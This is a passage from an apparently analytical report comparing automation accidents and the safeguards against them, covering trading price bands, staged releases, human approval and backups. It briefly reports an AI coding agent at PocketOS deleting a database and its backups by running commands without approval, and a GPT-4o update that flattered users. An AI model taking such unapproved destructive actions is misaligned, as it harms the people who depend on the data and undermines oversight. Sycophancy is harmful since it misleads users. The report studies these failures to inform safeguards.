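None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026) had recorded agents from different firms acting together in a live market, so they provide no example of a real crash caused by language-model agents. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that such behaviour does not occur, because researchers would need records from many firms to recognise it.

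People can crowd into the same trades without AI agents. Aldridge and Krawciw describe the 2026 collapse of Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund that relied on human judgement and borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. Many other investors held similar positions, and when prices turned, their combined selling moved most AI stocks by more than 30% in two weeks. Agents would make markets more fragile only if they behaved more alike than these investors did.

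Central banks nevertheless take the risk seriously. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank warned in a policy paper that firms using similar models and data may take similar positions and deepen a sell-off. It also said that better risk management and more personalised strategies could reduce herding. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 the Bank warned publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The advisers were concerned that similar models could make firms' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise.

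Regulators usually detect collusion by looking for communication or a shared intention, but learning programs can keep prices high without either, a separate problem that Goldstein raised in slides for the ECB.

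## Which causes the accidents share and where they differ

Five weaknesses recur in the accidents, but none of them fits every case. The table sets the main accidents side by side.

| Accident | What changed | Fault or weakness | How the harm spread | How fast | What should have stopped it | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Batteries ran for days, not hours | Clock error that grew with running time | The radar searched the wrong part of the sky | Built up over 20 hours | Regular restarts | No |
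| Flash Crash, 2010 | A huge, fast sale in a nervous market | Selling rule that followed volume | Programs resold to one another, and arbitrage carried the fall to shares | About half an hour | A price limit in the selling program | Partly, as prices recovered and exchanges cancelled some trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A new kind of order | Old code left on one server | Unwanted trades moved share prices | 45 minutes | A limit on orders leaving the router | Hardly, with trades cancelled in only six stocks |
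| The DAO, 2016 | Thirty times the expected money | Payment before the balance was updated | An attacker repeated one request | About six hours | A way to pause or correct the contract | Yes, by changing the whole blockchain |
| Epic sepsis model, tested 2021 | New hospitals and patients | Learned from cases doctors had already recognised | Hundreds of hospitals used it | Years | Independent tests before use | Not for patients it missed |
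| Zillow Offers, 2021 | More houses, slowing prices | Offers that were too high | Purchases ran ahead of resale results | Months | A cap on purchases until earlier houses sold | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A value that no test had used | Code read an input that did not exist | One file went to all customers | 78 minutes | A trial on a few machines | Yes, largely by hand over more than a week |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | New training signals | Training that rewarded flattery | Everyone got the same model | Days | A test for sycophancy | The update, but not what users did on its advice |
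| Crypto crash, 2025 | Sudden price fall after heavy borrowing | Forced sales at any price | Sales forced more sales | About half an hour | More buyers and larger reserves | No, though Binance repaid some customers |
| Waymo blackout, 2025 | Hundreds of cars met dark lights together | Too few remote workers for the requests | Waiting cars blocked streets | About an hour, after five quiet ones | Fewer requests or an earlier suspension | Not the delays to emergency crews |
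| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent ran commands without approval | A key to the whole account | One command deleted data and backups | Nine seconds | A confirmation or delay in the API | Yes, from off-site copies |

Baidu has not explained the stoppage in Wuhan, so it is hard to tell which causes it shares with the other accidents. Language-model trading agents have so far caused crashes only in simulations.

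### Five recurring causes

Most of these systems failed under a condition that was absent from testing. The Patriot failed after running for more than 20 hours, and Knight's old code ran when an order carried a certain flag. GPT-4o is an exception, because OpenAI's trial did include flattering answers, and the company measured whether users liked them. An untested condition is also suspiciously easy to find afterwards, since a system that passes its tests and then fails has usually met something the tests left out. This cause explains more when somebody could have identified the condition in advance. Army officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit with simple arithmetic, but the sequence of tiny trades that broke Balancer would have been much harder to predict.

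The CrowdStrike outage and the Parity freeze were so large because many copies failed together. At Knight, by contrast, seven of the eight servers worked correctly, and the trouble began because one copy was different. Identical copies are therefore dangerous only if they share a fault. Copies of a learned model can also fail to different degrees, as the Epic sepsis model did, because each hospital has different patients.

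Automated systems reacted to one another in the Flash Crash, the quant quake of 2007 and the crypto crash, but not in the CrowdStrike outage, where each computer would have crashed even if it had been the only one with the file. Even when there is a feedback loop, it may not cause most of the damage. Garcia Seuma estimates that on Hyperliquid, the later rounds of forced selling added only about a quarter to the first round.

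In several accidents, a backup ran out of capacity. Waymo's remote workers could not answer the surge of requests, and Hyperliquid's reserves could not absorb every failed position. In the Outlook and Teams outage of November 12, 2026, Microsoft's service sent traffic from failed servers to others, which became overloaded. A backup that can handle failures one at a time may be far too small when they happen together, so this cause often follows from a shared fault or shock. At PocketOS, by contrast, the off-site backup was the only safeguard that worked.

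The last cause is the lack of an automatic stop at the point of action. Knight and Railway both had controls, but in the wrong place. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and Railway delayed deletions on its website but not in its API. Two accidents don't fit this pattern well. In San Francisco, stopping caused the harm, and in the Flash Crash, the futures exchange did have an automatic stop. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the exchange's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

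The crypto crash had some form of all five causes. Hyperliquid had never used auto-deleveraging across pooled collateral, many Binance accounts depended on the same faulty prices, forced sales set off more forced sales, reserves ran short, and there was no market-wide circuit breaker. Most of the programs involved did what their makers intended. The list of causes can help an investigator decide where to look, but an accident that has all five may still have one main trigger, which in this case was the tariff news.

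### Where the accidents differ

The accidents differ in speed. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and only safeguards that are already in place can help in an accident that fast. Hospitals used the original sepsis model for years. People have time to act in a slower accident, but they may have no evidence that they need to. Zillow could have stopped buying houses on any day in the summer of 2021, but it had to wait months to learn what each house would sell for.

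The accidents also differ in who bore the harm. Knight's and Zillow's investors bore much of the loss, which gave both firms a strong reason to find out what had happened. Waymo's stopped cars delayed emergency crews who had never chosen to use them. Harm to outsiders is also harder to measure. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the state regulator that the city's records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how the cars affected the emergency response.

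Some accidents came from faults in code that an engineer could find and fix, as at CrowdStrike. In others, parts that worked individually interacted badly. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote of the Flash Crash that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

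Whether an investigator blames the software or its users depends partly on what counts as a failure. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker, and 10 sailors died. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy's report blamed the crew and found that the ship's software had performed flawlessly, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Software can meet its specification and still confuse the people who use it. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a classification by Skraaning and colleagues that accounts for this by treating a mismatch between a design and its users as a separate category from broken components and bad interactions between components.

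Fixed rules and learned behaviour need different repairs. CrowdStrike could add the missing check, but OpenAI had no single faulty line to correct, so it restored an earlier model that still flattered people, though less. The effects of a fixed rule are not always easier to predict, however. The selling program in the Flash Crash followed one short instruction, but its effect depended on what every other program was doing.

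A latent fault ordinarily does harm when circumstances happen to trigger it, but an attacker may search for one, as at Balancer. Compound's faulty rewards fall somewhere in between, since users could simply claim what the code offered them.

### Three factors in the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the risk of an automated decision into three parts:

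expected loss = chance of an error × chance that it takes effect before anyone catches it × average damage if it does

In one example, a lender's system makes an error in 3% of decisions, and each error that takes effect costs $50,000. If 85% of errors take effect, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. If human reviewers catch enough errors that only 15% take effect, the expected loss falls to $225, although the system is no more accurate.

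At PocketOS, the middle factor grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes a destructive command once in 100,000 steps, each such command would cost $100,000, and a person who approves every step catches 95% of them. The expected loss is then five cents per step. If the agent runs its commands without approval and nothing else stops them, the loss rises to a dollar per step, even though the model is the same.

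The DAO's code stayed the same while its fund grew to thirty times the expected size, so the same attack could take thirty times as much. The chance that someone would find the fault probably grew as well, because a larger fund gives more people a reason to search for one. The Epic sepsis model became more likely to make an error when it was moved to hospitals that it suited less well.

Srivastava and Sah's own application to Knight is less convincing. They put the loss at $440 million, the possible exposure at $500 million and the chance of an error taking effect at 0.9, and conclude that the chance of an error was about 0.98 for each release. This calculation wrongly treats a single loss as the average loss per release. If the chance of an error had been 1 in 100, the average loss would have been $4.5 million per release, and Knight could still have lost $440 million on the day a release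 went wrong. With the final loss of more than $460 million that the SEC found, the same calculation gives a probability above 1, which is impossible.

They also argue that companies spend too much on preventing errors and too little on catching them. That may be true, but the formula does not show it, because halving the chance of an error and halving the chance of missing it reduce the expected loss equally. The argument depends on which is cheaper to halve. It would hold if companies had already made the cheap improvements to accuracy but neglected oversight. In the Knight example, the better testing they imagine cuts the loss by 90% and the better oversight by 83%, so by their own figures testing helps slightly more.

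The formula also assumes that harm requires an error. That fits Knight and CrowdStrike, but in the Flash Crash much of the harm came from programs that followed their instructions. If the whole market's behaviour counted as the error, no single firm could estimate the chance of it or reduce that chance alone. The formula further assumes that the level of automation does not affect the chance of an error. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may have been false at Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing.

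### Testing the list on larger collections

Famous accidents are a biased sample. If there are 100 sudden failures and 100 slow ones, and half of the sudden ones but only one in twenty of the slow ones become public, the public record will hold 50 sudden failures and 5 slow ones. Sudden failures will then look ten times as common as slow ones. *Five AI Fails* (2021), from the American research organisation MITRE, points out that some feedback loops do harm that appears only when many people's cases are added together. A recommendation system that pushes each user slightly towards more extreme articles may never produce an event that anyone would report.

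The VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, offers a broader sample. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 reports by keyword and found 459 that might involve automation. Nash then coded these for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with it, which left 189. In 75% of the incidents, people had to step in to resolve the problem.

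Nash also found that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse, as when Microsoft's servers passed on too much traffic. Most of the accidents in the table also needed people to fix them, which is why a shortage of people is so damaging. Nash draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that fixing an automated system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. Knight's technicians, for example, spread the fault by removing the new code.

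The 75% figure is probably too high for automated systems in general, because a company has little reason to publish a report when a program repairs a fault before customers notice. On the other hand, a published report may leave out manual work. The coding records what automation did but not which of the five causes was present, so it cannot show which cause is most common.

Aviation accidents are a harder test because investigators examine them in unusual detail. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which supports two items on the list. Failures spread through links between automated systems, and backup equipment could share a hidden dependence with the equipment it backed up, so that both could fail together. One system could also compensate for another's misbehaviour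 until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from.

The aviation study also suggests a sixth cause, that people often cannot tell what the automation is doing. Crews faced too many alerts, displays that showed changes of settings poorly, and uncertainty about which system was in control. Knight's staff had the same difficulty with their monitoring tool, and PocketOS did not know how much its key could do. CrowdStrike fits less well, because it withdrew its file within 78 minutes and still had millions of computers to repair.

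Automatic stops can also fail or do harm. The study found that automated protections sometimes missed a failure, raised false alarms that led crews to take the wrong action, or overrode pilots who were trying to recover. Similarly, in 2010, many firms' trading systems paused to protect the firms, which left the market without buyers.

Neither collection was compiled to find out whether a system had first worked well in a limited setting. They support the list as an account of how automation goes wrong, but they cannot show that wider use makes any of these causes more common.

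### The missing record of uneventful use

A list of accidents can show that a cause was present, but measuring how much it raised the risk also requires looking at uses in which nothing went wrong. According to KUNC (2011), a group that advises America's aviation regulator studied thousands of normal flights as well as hundreds with incidents or accidents. Manual flying errors occurred in a majority of the accidents but also on one normal flight in four, so the accident figure alone makes them look more decisive than they are.

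Suppose that there are 10 accidents in a million flights and that 6 of them involve such an error.

| | Flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a manual flying error | 250,000 | 6 | 24 |
| Without one | 750,000 | 4 | 5.3 |

The error makes an accident about 4.5 times as likely. If 60% of normal flights had also contained the error, finding it in 6 out of 10 accidents would have shown no added risk.

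Such comparisons are possible in aviation because flights are counted. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives figures for both accidents and traffic going back to 1958. Collections of AI incidents usually have no equivalent count of use. Srivastava and Sah add that most of them do not record how automated a system was when it failed. They estimate that a proper test of whether automation raises the risk of harm would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and the number of systems in use. It would also need records of near misses, errors that somebody caught in time, to separate the chance that an error occurs from the chance that nobody catches it.

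The same gap makes it hard to judge whether ignored warnings are another shared cause. Israeli data revealed the Patriot's drift, a forum member found The DAO's fault, and some of OpenAI's testers thought the new model felt wrong. But large organisations receive warnings all the time, and investigators go back through old messages only after an accident. Judging how alarming Knight's 97 unread e-mails should have looked would require counting the mornings when similar e-mails arrived and nothing happened.

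## Which safeguards carry over from one field to another

A safeguard carries over to another field only if the conditions it depends on exist there too. A trading pause helps if buyers return while it lasts, and a backup helps if the failing system cannot delete it. Several firms that had accidents already had the right kind of safeguard, but one of these conditions was missing.

### Staged release

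A staged release catches a fault if it appears in the first group of machines, while people are watching, and on something they measure. Suppose a fault strikes each machine at random with probability *r* per day, and the first group has *n* machines. By the rule of three, the group must run for about

3 / (*n* × *r*) days

to have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. With 10,000 machines, a fault that strikes one machine in 1,000 each day takes about seven hours to appear. One that strikes a machine in 10 million each day takes about eight years, although it would hit a fleet of a million machines every ten days or so.

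Waiting does not reveal a fault that appears only when many cases occur at once. American stock exchanges learned this from price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its recent price. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes a careful rollout. In April 2013 the exchanges applied the bands to large companies and heavily traded funds, leaving out the start and end of the day. From that August they added smaller companies and the opening minutes, and they finished in May 2014. The bands had been running in full for 15 months when hundreds of funds fell together one morning and trading did not restart properly after a pause, a problem that no single share could have revealed.

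In a staged release, what developers measure matters as much as how many users they test on, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o showed. Developers also need a safe version to return to. Knight Capital no longer had one once its customers were sending a new kind of order.

### Limits on size, rate and spending

An automatic limit checks each action just before it takes effect and refuses any that is too large or comes too soon. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a limit on a personal AI agent, also called AllPath, that has traded since August 2026 in a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. Fixed code caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, and the agent cannot change either cap. However bad its reasoning, the agent can commit at most the product of the two caps each day. Hypothetical caps of $2,000 per order and ten trades per day would limit it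 to $20,000 a day.

Such caps protect the account's owner but not the market. Even if each of the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood had these caps, together they could sell $3 billion of shares in a day.

A limit can also exist without ever taking effect. One of AllPath's rules let it keep adding to its Nvidia holding while the holding was below 12, meaning 12% of the account. But the system recorded a 12% holding as 0.12, so the rule would have stopped the purchases only at twelve times the value of the whole account. The agent found the mistake in its nightly review, and the owner approved the correction. Sending a test order that the limit should have blocked would also have revealed the mistake.

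Limits on size and rate do little to prevent harm from a single ordinary action, such as the deletion at PocketOS, or from the content of an answer, as with GPT-4o. Those cases require limits on the kind of action.

### When stopping does harm

A kill switch is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A robotaxi in a traffic lane has no such state, and neither does a trading program halfway through closing a position. Suppose a firm owns $10 million of shares and has an equal bet that they will fall. If a kill switch stops the program after it has sold the shares but before it has closed the bet, a 2% rise in the share price costs the firm $200,000.

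AllPath had a small accident of this kind. It had sold some shares, but for two and a half hours it could not sell the related options (contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell at a set price) because a program it relied on to reach the options market had disappeared. AllPath logged 18 failed attempts before the sales went through.

Zhang's remedy is to limit only the actions that add risk. AllPath's value caps never block the sale of an option it already owns, because a control that traps the owner in a position is also dangerous. But this exemption is safe only if the system's record of what it owns is correct. In another incident, the broker's computer sent AllPath a reply that looked like a success but contained no order number. AllPath recorded the trades as submitted and used up five of its one-time trading rules on orders that did not exist. A program with a mistaken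 record could enlarge its position with an order meant to close it, so the limit should rely on an independent record, such as the broker's.

An agent that edits a database is often easier to stop. Many databases can treat a group of changes as all or nothing, so an interruption cancels the whole group.

### How price bands work

After the Flash Crash of 2010, the exchanges began pausing trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. Price bands, officially called "limit up-limit down" (LULD), later replaced those pauses. Under the current rules, explained in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a computer averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For large companies with shares above $3, the band is normally 5% each way, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. For smaller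 companies, it is 10%.

If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. Otherwise every exchange stops trading the share for at least five minutes, and the exchange that lists it holds an auction to set a new price. In 2025, shares and funds reached the edge of their price bands 97,195 times, and only 11% of these cases led to a pause.

A slow fall can fail to trigger a pause because the five-minute average used to set the price bands falls too. When a price falls steadily, that average is about equal to the price two and a half minutes earlier. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its average, well inside a 5% band, even though it loses about 10% in ten minutes. For the same reason, the pause never started when Wang and Saxena's simulated agents sold on a false headline.

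### The test of August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the opening. According to the SEC staff's summary, which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had risen back above its opening price by 9:40.

The bands paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. One financial adviser had placed orders to sell clients' funds if they fell by 15%, but prices dropped so fast that the funds sold at about 30% down.

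Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared the funds that paused with those that did not. The quarter of funds with the biggest jump in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose offers to buy and sell had shrunk most were five times as likely to pause as those whose offers had shrunk least. The pauses therefore reflected a real shortage of buyers and sellers.

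Problems arose when trading restarted. Some pauses began within a minute of the opening or of a restart, according to the fund industry's trade body, ICI. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 paused. (The covering note reverses the split, but the breakdown by trading volume adds up to 90.) Fifty funds paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of the pauses came while prices were climbing back from their lows, which means the bands were delaying the recovery in those cases.

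A separate circuit breaker, which would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes, did not trigger because its data were out of date. It responds to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, and the published index fell by only 5.2%. But the index used Friday's prices for the many shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. At current prices, the shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the index, were down 8%. A pause might not have helped, since prices recovered within minutes.

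### Repairing the restart

Before the rules changed, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened it, and trading could sometimes resume without a price band. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended both practices. All exchanges must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen the share, unless a technical fault prevents it from doing so.

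The listing exchanges also changed their auctions. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2016) describes Nasdaq's version. Suppose trading in a share pauses at a lower band of $19. At first, the auction cannot set a price below $18.05, 5% below the band. If sell orders would push the price lower, Nasdaq extends the pause by five minutes, which gives more buyers time to arrive, and lowers the limit to $17.10. It repeats this, lowering the limit to $16.15 and so on, until the orders balance.

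The exchanges reported in 2018 that since these changes, prices had been steadier after pauses, including during a volatile period that February, though nothing like August 24 had happened again. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the bands permanent. It cites research by SEC economists that found the bands reduced extreme temporary price moves, although the result depended on the method. When a share reached the edge of its band, trading returned to normal in under five seconds more than 90% of the time.

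The exchanges had found fewer cancelled trades, but they counted all of a share's cancellations in one day as a single event. Moise and Flaherty counted every trade and found no overall reduction compared with the earlier pauses. They also found more pauses in smaller companies' shares. The SEC replied that faulty opening prices, which a later amendment corrected, could explain a similar unfavourable result. The bands probably prevent the worst prices, such as the one-cent trades of 2010, but the evidence that they make ordinary trading calmer is weaker.

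The width of price bands is a compromise, because wide bands let through trades at absurd prices and narrow ones interrupt trading when a share's value has really changed. Until a 2019 order, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large company's share that was 8% below its average could trade at 9:44 but not at 9:45. The exchanges found a cluster of trading pauses at 9:45 that were unrelated to volatility. When they proposed using the narrow bands from the start of the day, past data suggested that pauses could quadruple, but they expected traders to adapt.

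Economists have also asked whether a limit can speed up a fall as the price approaches it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argues in his theoretical paper *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile. The number of pauses in August 2015 does not show whether this happens, because a fall to the limit triggers a pause whether or not traders rushed to sell. A better test would compare shares close to their bands with similar shares that had fallen as far but had wider bands.

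Exchanges are about to extend the price bands to overnight trading, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives December 6, 2026 as the expected start. The exchanges could not carry the daytime safeguard over unchanged, because its pause relies on buyers arriving within minutes, and buyers might not come that quickly at 2 a.m. The overnight bands will be 20% each way and will not trigger automatic pauses. If an exchange does halt a share at night, the share stays halted until a later session, when more people are trading.

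### A pause for agents that share no exchange

A trading pause needs a common point that every order passes through. AI agents that trade American shares have such a point, whichever model they use. Agents that run commands on different companies' servers have no common point, but many of them share a hosting company or a model developer that might be able to pause them.

A host could, for example, delay all deletions if its customers suddenly requested ten times as many as usual. This would be much like a trading pause, since the host can count requests across all its customers, hold every request, and give the owners time to check them. A model developer could stop one model everywhere, but that would also interrupt agents doing harmless work, some of them halfway through a task. The developer would also often have less information than the host, because it may see a command without knowing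 whether it targets a live database.

Zhang's agent has its own breaker, which restricts the agent without stopping it. The agent can normally change its trading strategies by itself. If the account falls by more than a set fraction from its peak, each change again needs the owner's approval until the owner resets the breaker. The breaker has never tripped, so nobody knows how well it works. If thousands of agents had breakers that made them stop buying at the same moment, they could leave a market without buyers, as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010.

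### What human approval catches and costs

AllPath provides some of the few published figures on human approval of a working agent. For two and a half weeks, every strategy change the agent proposed in its nightly review needed approval from its owner, the paper's first author. The owner accepted four and rejected two. The rejected changes had passed every automatic check, but they would have meant buying more chip shares after a price rise, and the owner expected prices to come back down.

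For the next five weeks, the agent applied these changes itself, 56 in all. The owner still approved changes proposed in conversation, and later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules the agent had added alone, half of them after eight days or more. As Zhang says, removing a rule does not prove that it was bad. But the owner still supervised the agent without the approval step, only about a week later.

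The owner decided on 72 strategy changes and orders and rejected four. Someone who approves 17 proposals for every one they reject may stop reading closely, and an owner who is writing a paper about the system is probably more attentive than most.

An approval step can only catch errors in actions that the system requests. All four of AllPath's live strategies were once marked as drafts, so for days nothing checked for the price falls that should have made it sell. Every screen looked normal, and the automatic checks missed the problem. The owner found it by hand and then added a permanent "not monitored" label. Of the 20 faults and incidents that Zhang lists, only six arose in live running. An independent reviewer, whose job was to attack each change before release, caught 13, and the last entry is a precaution built into the design.

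Approval also takes time. The six nightly proposals waited a median of 8.8 hours for a decision, and the longest wait, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours. The only figure for orders, a delay of roughly 20 to 120 minutes, comes from a note the agent wrote for itself. In the note's two examples, both involving Micron shares, a sale meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038, and a purchase meant for below $1,030 went through at $1,034. Such delays are tolerable for an agent that trades a few times a week, but they make approval useless in a crash that lasts half an hour.

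The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of requests. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request can check 480 in an eight-hour day.

| Requests per day | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,083 |

These are averages, and a surge can overwhelm the staff long before the average does, as happened to Waymo. Srivastava and Sah add the cost of oversight to the expected loss and look for the level of automation that makes the total smallest. For a single kind of request, the rule is simple. Checking it is worthwhile if

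*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the damage and *k* the cost of the check. If a check costs 50 cents and reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests, a request that could do $10,000 of damage is worth checking as long as at least one in 16,000 is harmful. If it could do only $10 of damage, at least one in 16 would have to be. A company should therefore send people the deletions and large payments and let the agent read files unsupervised.

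### Undoing the damage

Restoring a backup is the most reliable remedy for lost data, if the failing system could not reach the backup. One command deleted both PocketOS's database and its visible backups. The backup must also be older than the damage. Kaffes's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* warns that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. With AllPath it could take longer. In at least six of the 11 cases where the owner removed a rule, a system that kept old versions for only a week would have lost the version from before the change. AllPath keeps every version, in a history that it can add to but not rewrite.

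Kaffes also recommends recording what each agent changed, when, and who relied on the change next. Later actions based on the change are the hardest to undo. A company can restore a price list in minutes, but by then customers may have bought at the wrong prices.

The same problem arises when exchanges cancel trades. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 shares of a fund at $20 during a crash and immediately sells 1,000 borrowed shares of an almost identical fund at $21. If the exchange cancels the purchase and both funds recover to $30, the dealer has to buy back the borrowed shares at a loss of $9,000. A dealer who fears this may not buy during a crash. The SEC therefore counts fewer canceled trades as a benefit of the price bands, and Nasdaq's new rules do not let traders ask it to cancel trades made in a reopening auction.

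A delay makes an action easier to undo because it leaves time before anyone relies on the result. American shares normally change hands one business day after a trade, so an exchange can cancel a bad trade before the shares and money move. The waiting period that held the ether stolen from The DAO happened to leave time to reverse the theft. The power to reverse an action should also belong to someone other than whoever took it. Knight, for example, would have wanted to cancel its own trades at the expense of the people on the other side.

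### Different suppliers and its price

If a company has two suppliers that each fail one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If a tenth of each supplier's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 10,000 days. That is a hundred times as often, but still a tenth as often as a single supplier fails. The company also has to pay two suppliers, and at least one of them is out of order nearly twice as often as a single supplier would be.

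On August 24, 2015, two of the three large funds that track the S&P 500, SPY and Vanguard's VOO, stayed fairly close to the market, while trading in the third, IVV, paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between IVV's buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times its usual size. An investor who could trade any of the three could have avoided IVV. But spreading money across many American share funds would have been little protection, because the quarter of funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved with it least.

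Variety can also hinder a joint response. One purpose of the 2017 repairs was to make the listing exchanges reopen shares in the same way.

For AI agents, using different kinds of checks may help more than using different models, since models from different companies share many errors. AllPath's code, owner and independent reviewer mostly caught different things. The code rejected none of the strategy changes that reached it, but it kept the agent from raising its own authority and stopped out-of-date proposals from overwriting newer ones.

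### What the law requires

American rules require automatic safeguards on share trades at both the broker and the trading venue. The market access rule requires brokers to block orders that break preset limits before they reach an exchange. Under the price band plan, exchanges and other trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands, and the listing exchange must pause trading in a share that stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds during the normal trading day. Because these duties fall on brokers and trading venues, an AI agent's orders must pass the same checks as a person's. Neither rule requires the agent's owner to approve its trades or test it on a small account first.

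The EU's AI Act relies more on people. Srivastava and Sah note that it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in areas including health care, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Companies have to work out how much oversight is enough, and Srivastava and Sah's formula is partly meant to help with that. Whether an agent falls within these areas depends on its job. PocketOS's coding agent worked on car rental software, which is in none of them, and it had no intermediary like a broker or exchange between it and the database.

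### Where each safeguard fits

| Safeguard | Conditions for it to transfer | Fields where they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The fault appears quickly on a few machines, someone measures it, and the old version is still safe | Security updates and most other software; less so rare road events and market-wide reactions |
| Limits on size, rate and spending | The harm is countable, and the limit applies at the last step, beyond the system's control | Trading, payments, house buying, agents' deletions |
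| Kill switch | The system has a safe state to stop in | Order routers, most coding agents; robotaxis only if they can reach the kerb |
| Trading pause | Everything passes through one point, the data are current, and others can step in during the pause | Stock exchanges in the daytime; possibly hosting companies |
| Human approval | Requests are few, delay is cheap, and the reviewer can see the true state of the system | Large payments, deletions, changes of strategy |
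| Backups and reversal | The copy is out of reach and older than the damage, and few people have relied on the result | Databases, software, share trades cancelled the same day |
| Different suppliers or models | Their failures have different causes, and switching is quick | Hosting and backups; less so AI models that share errors |
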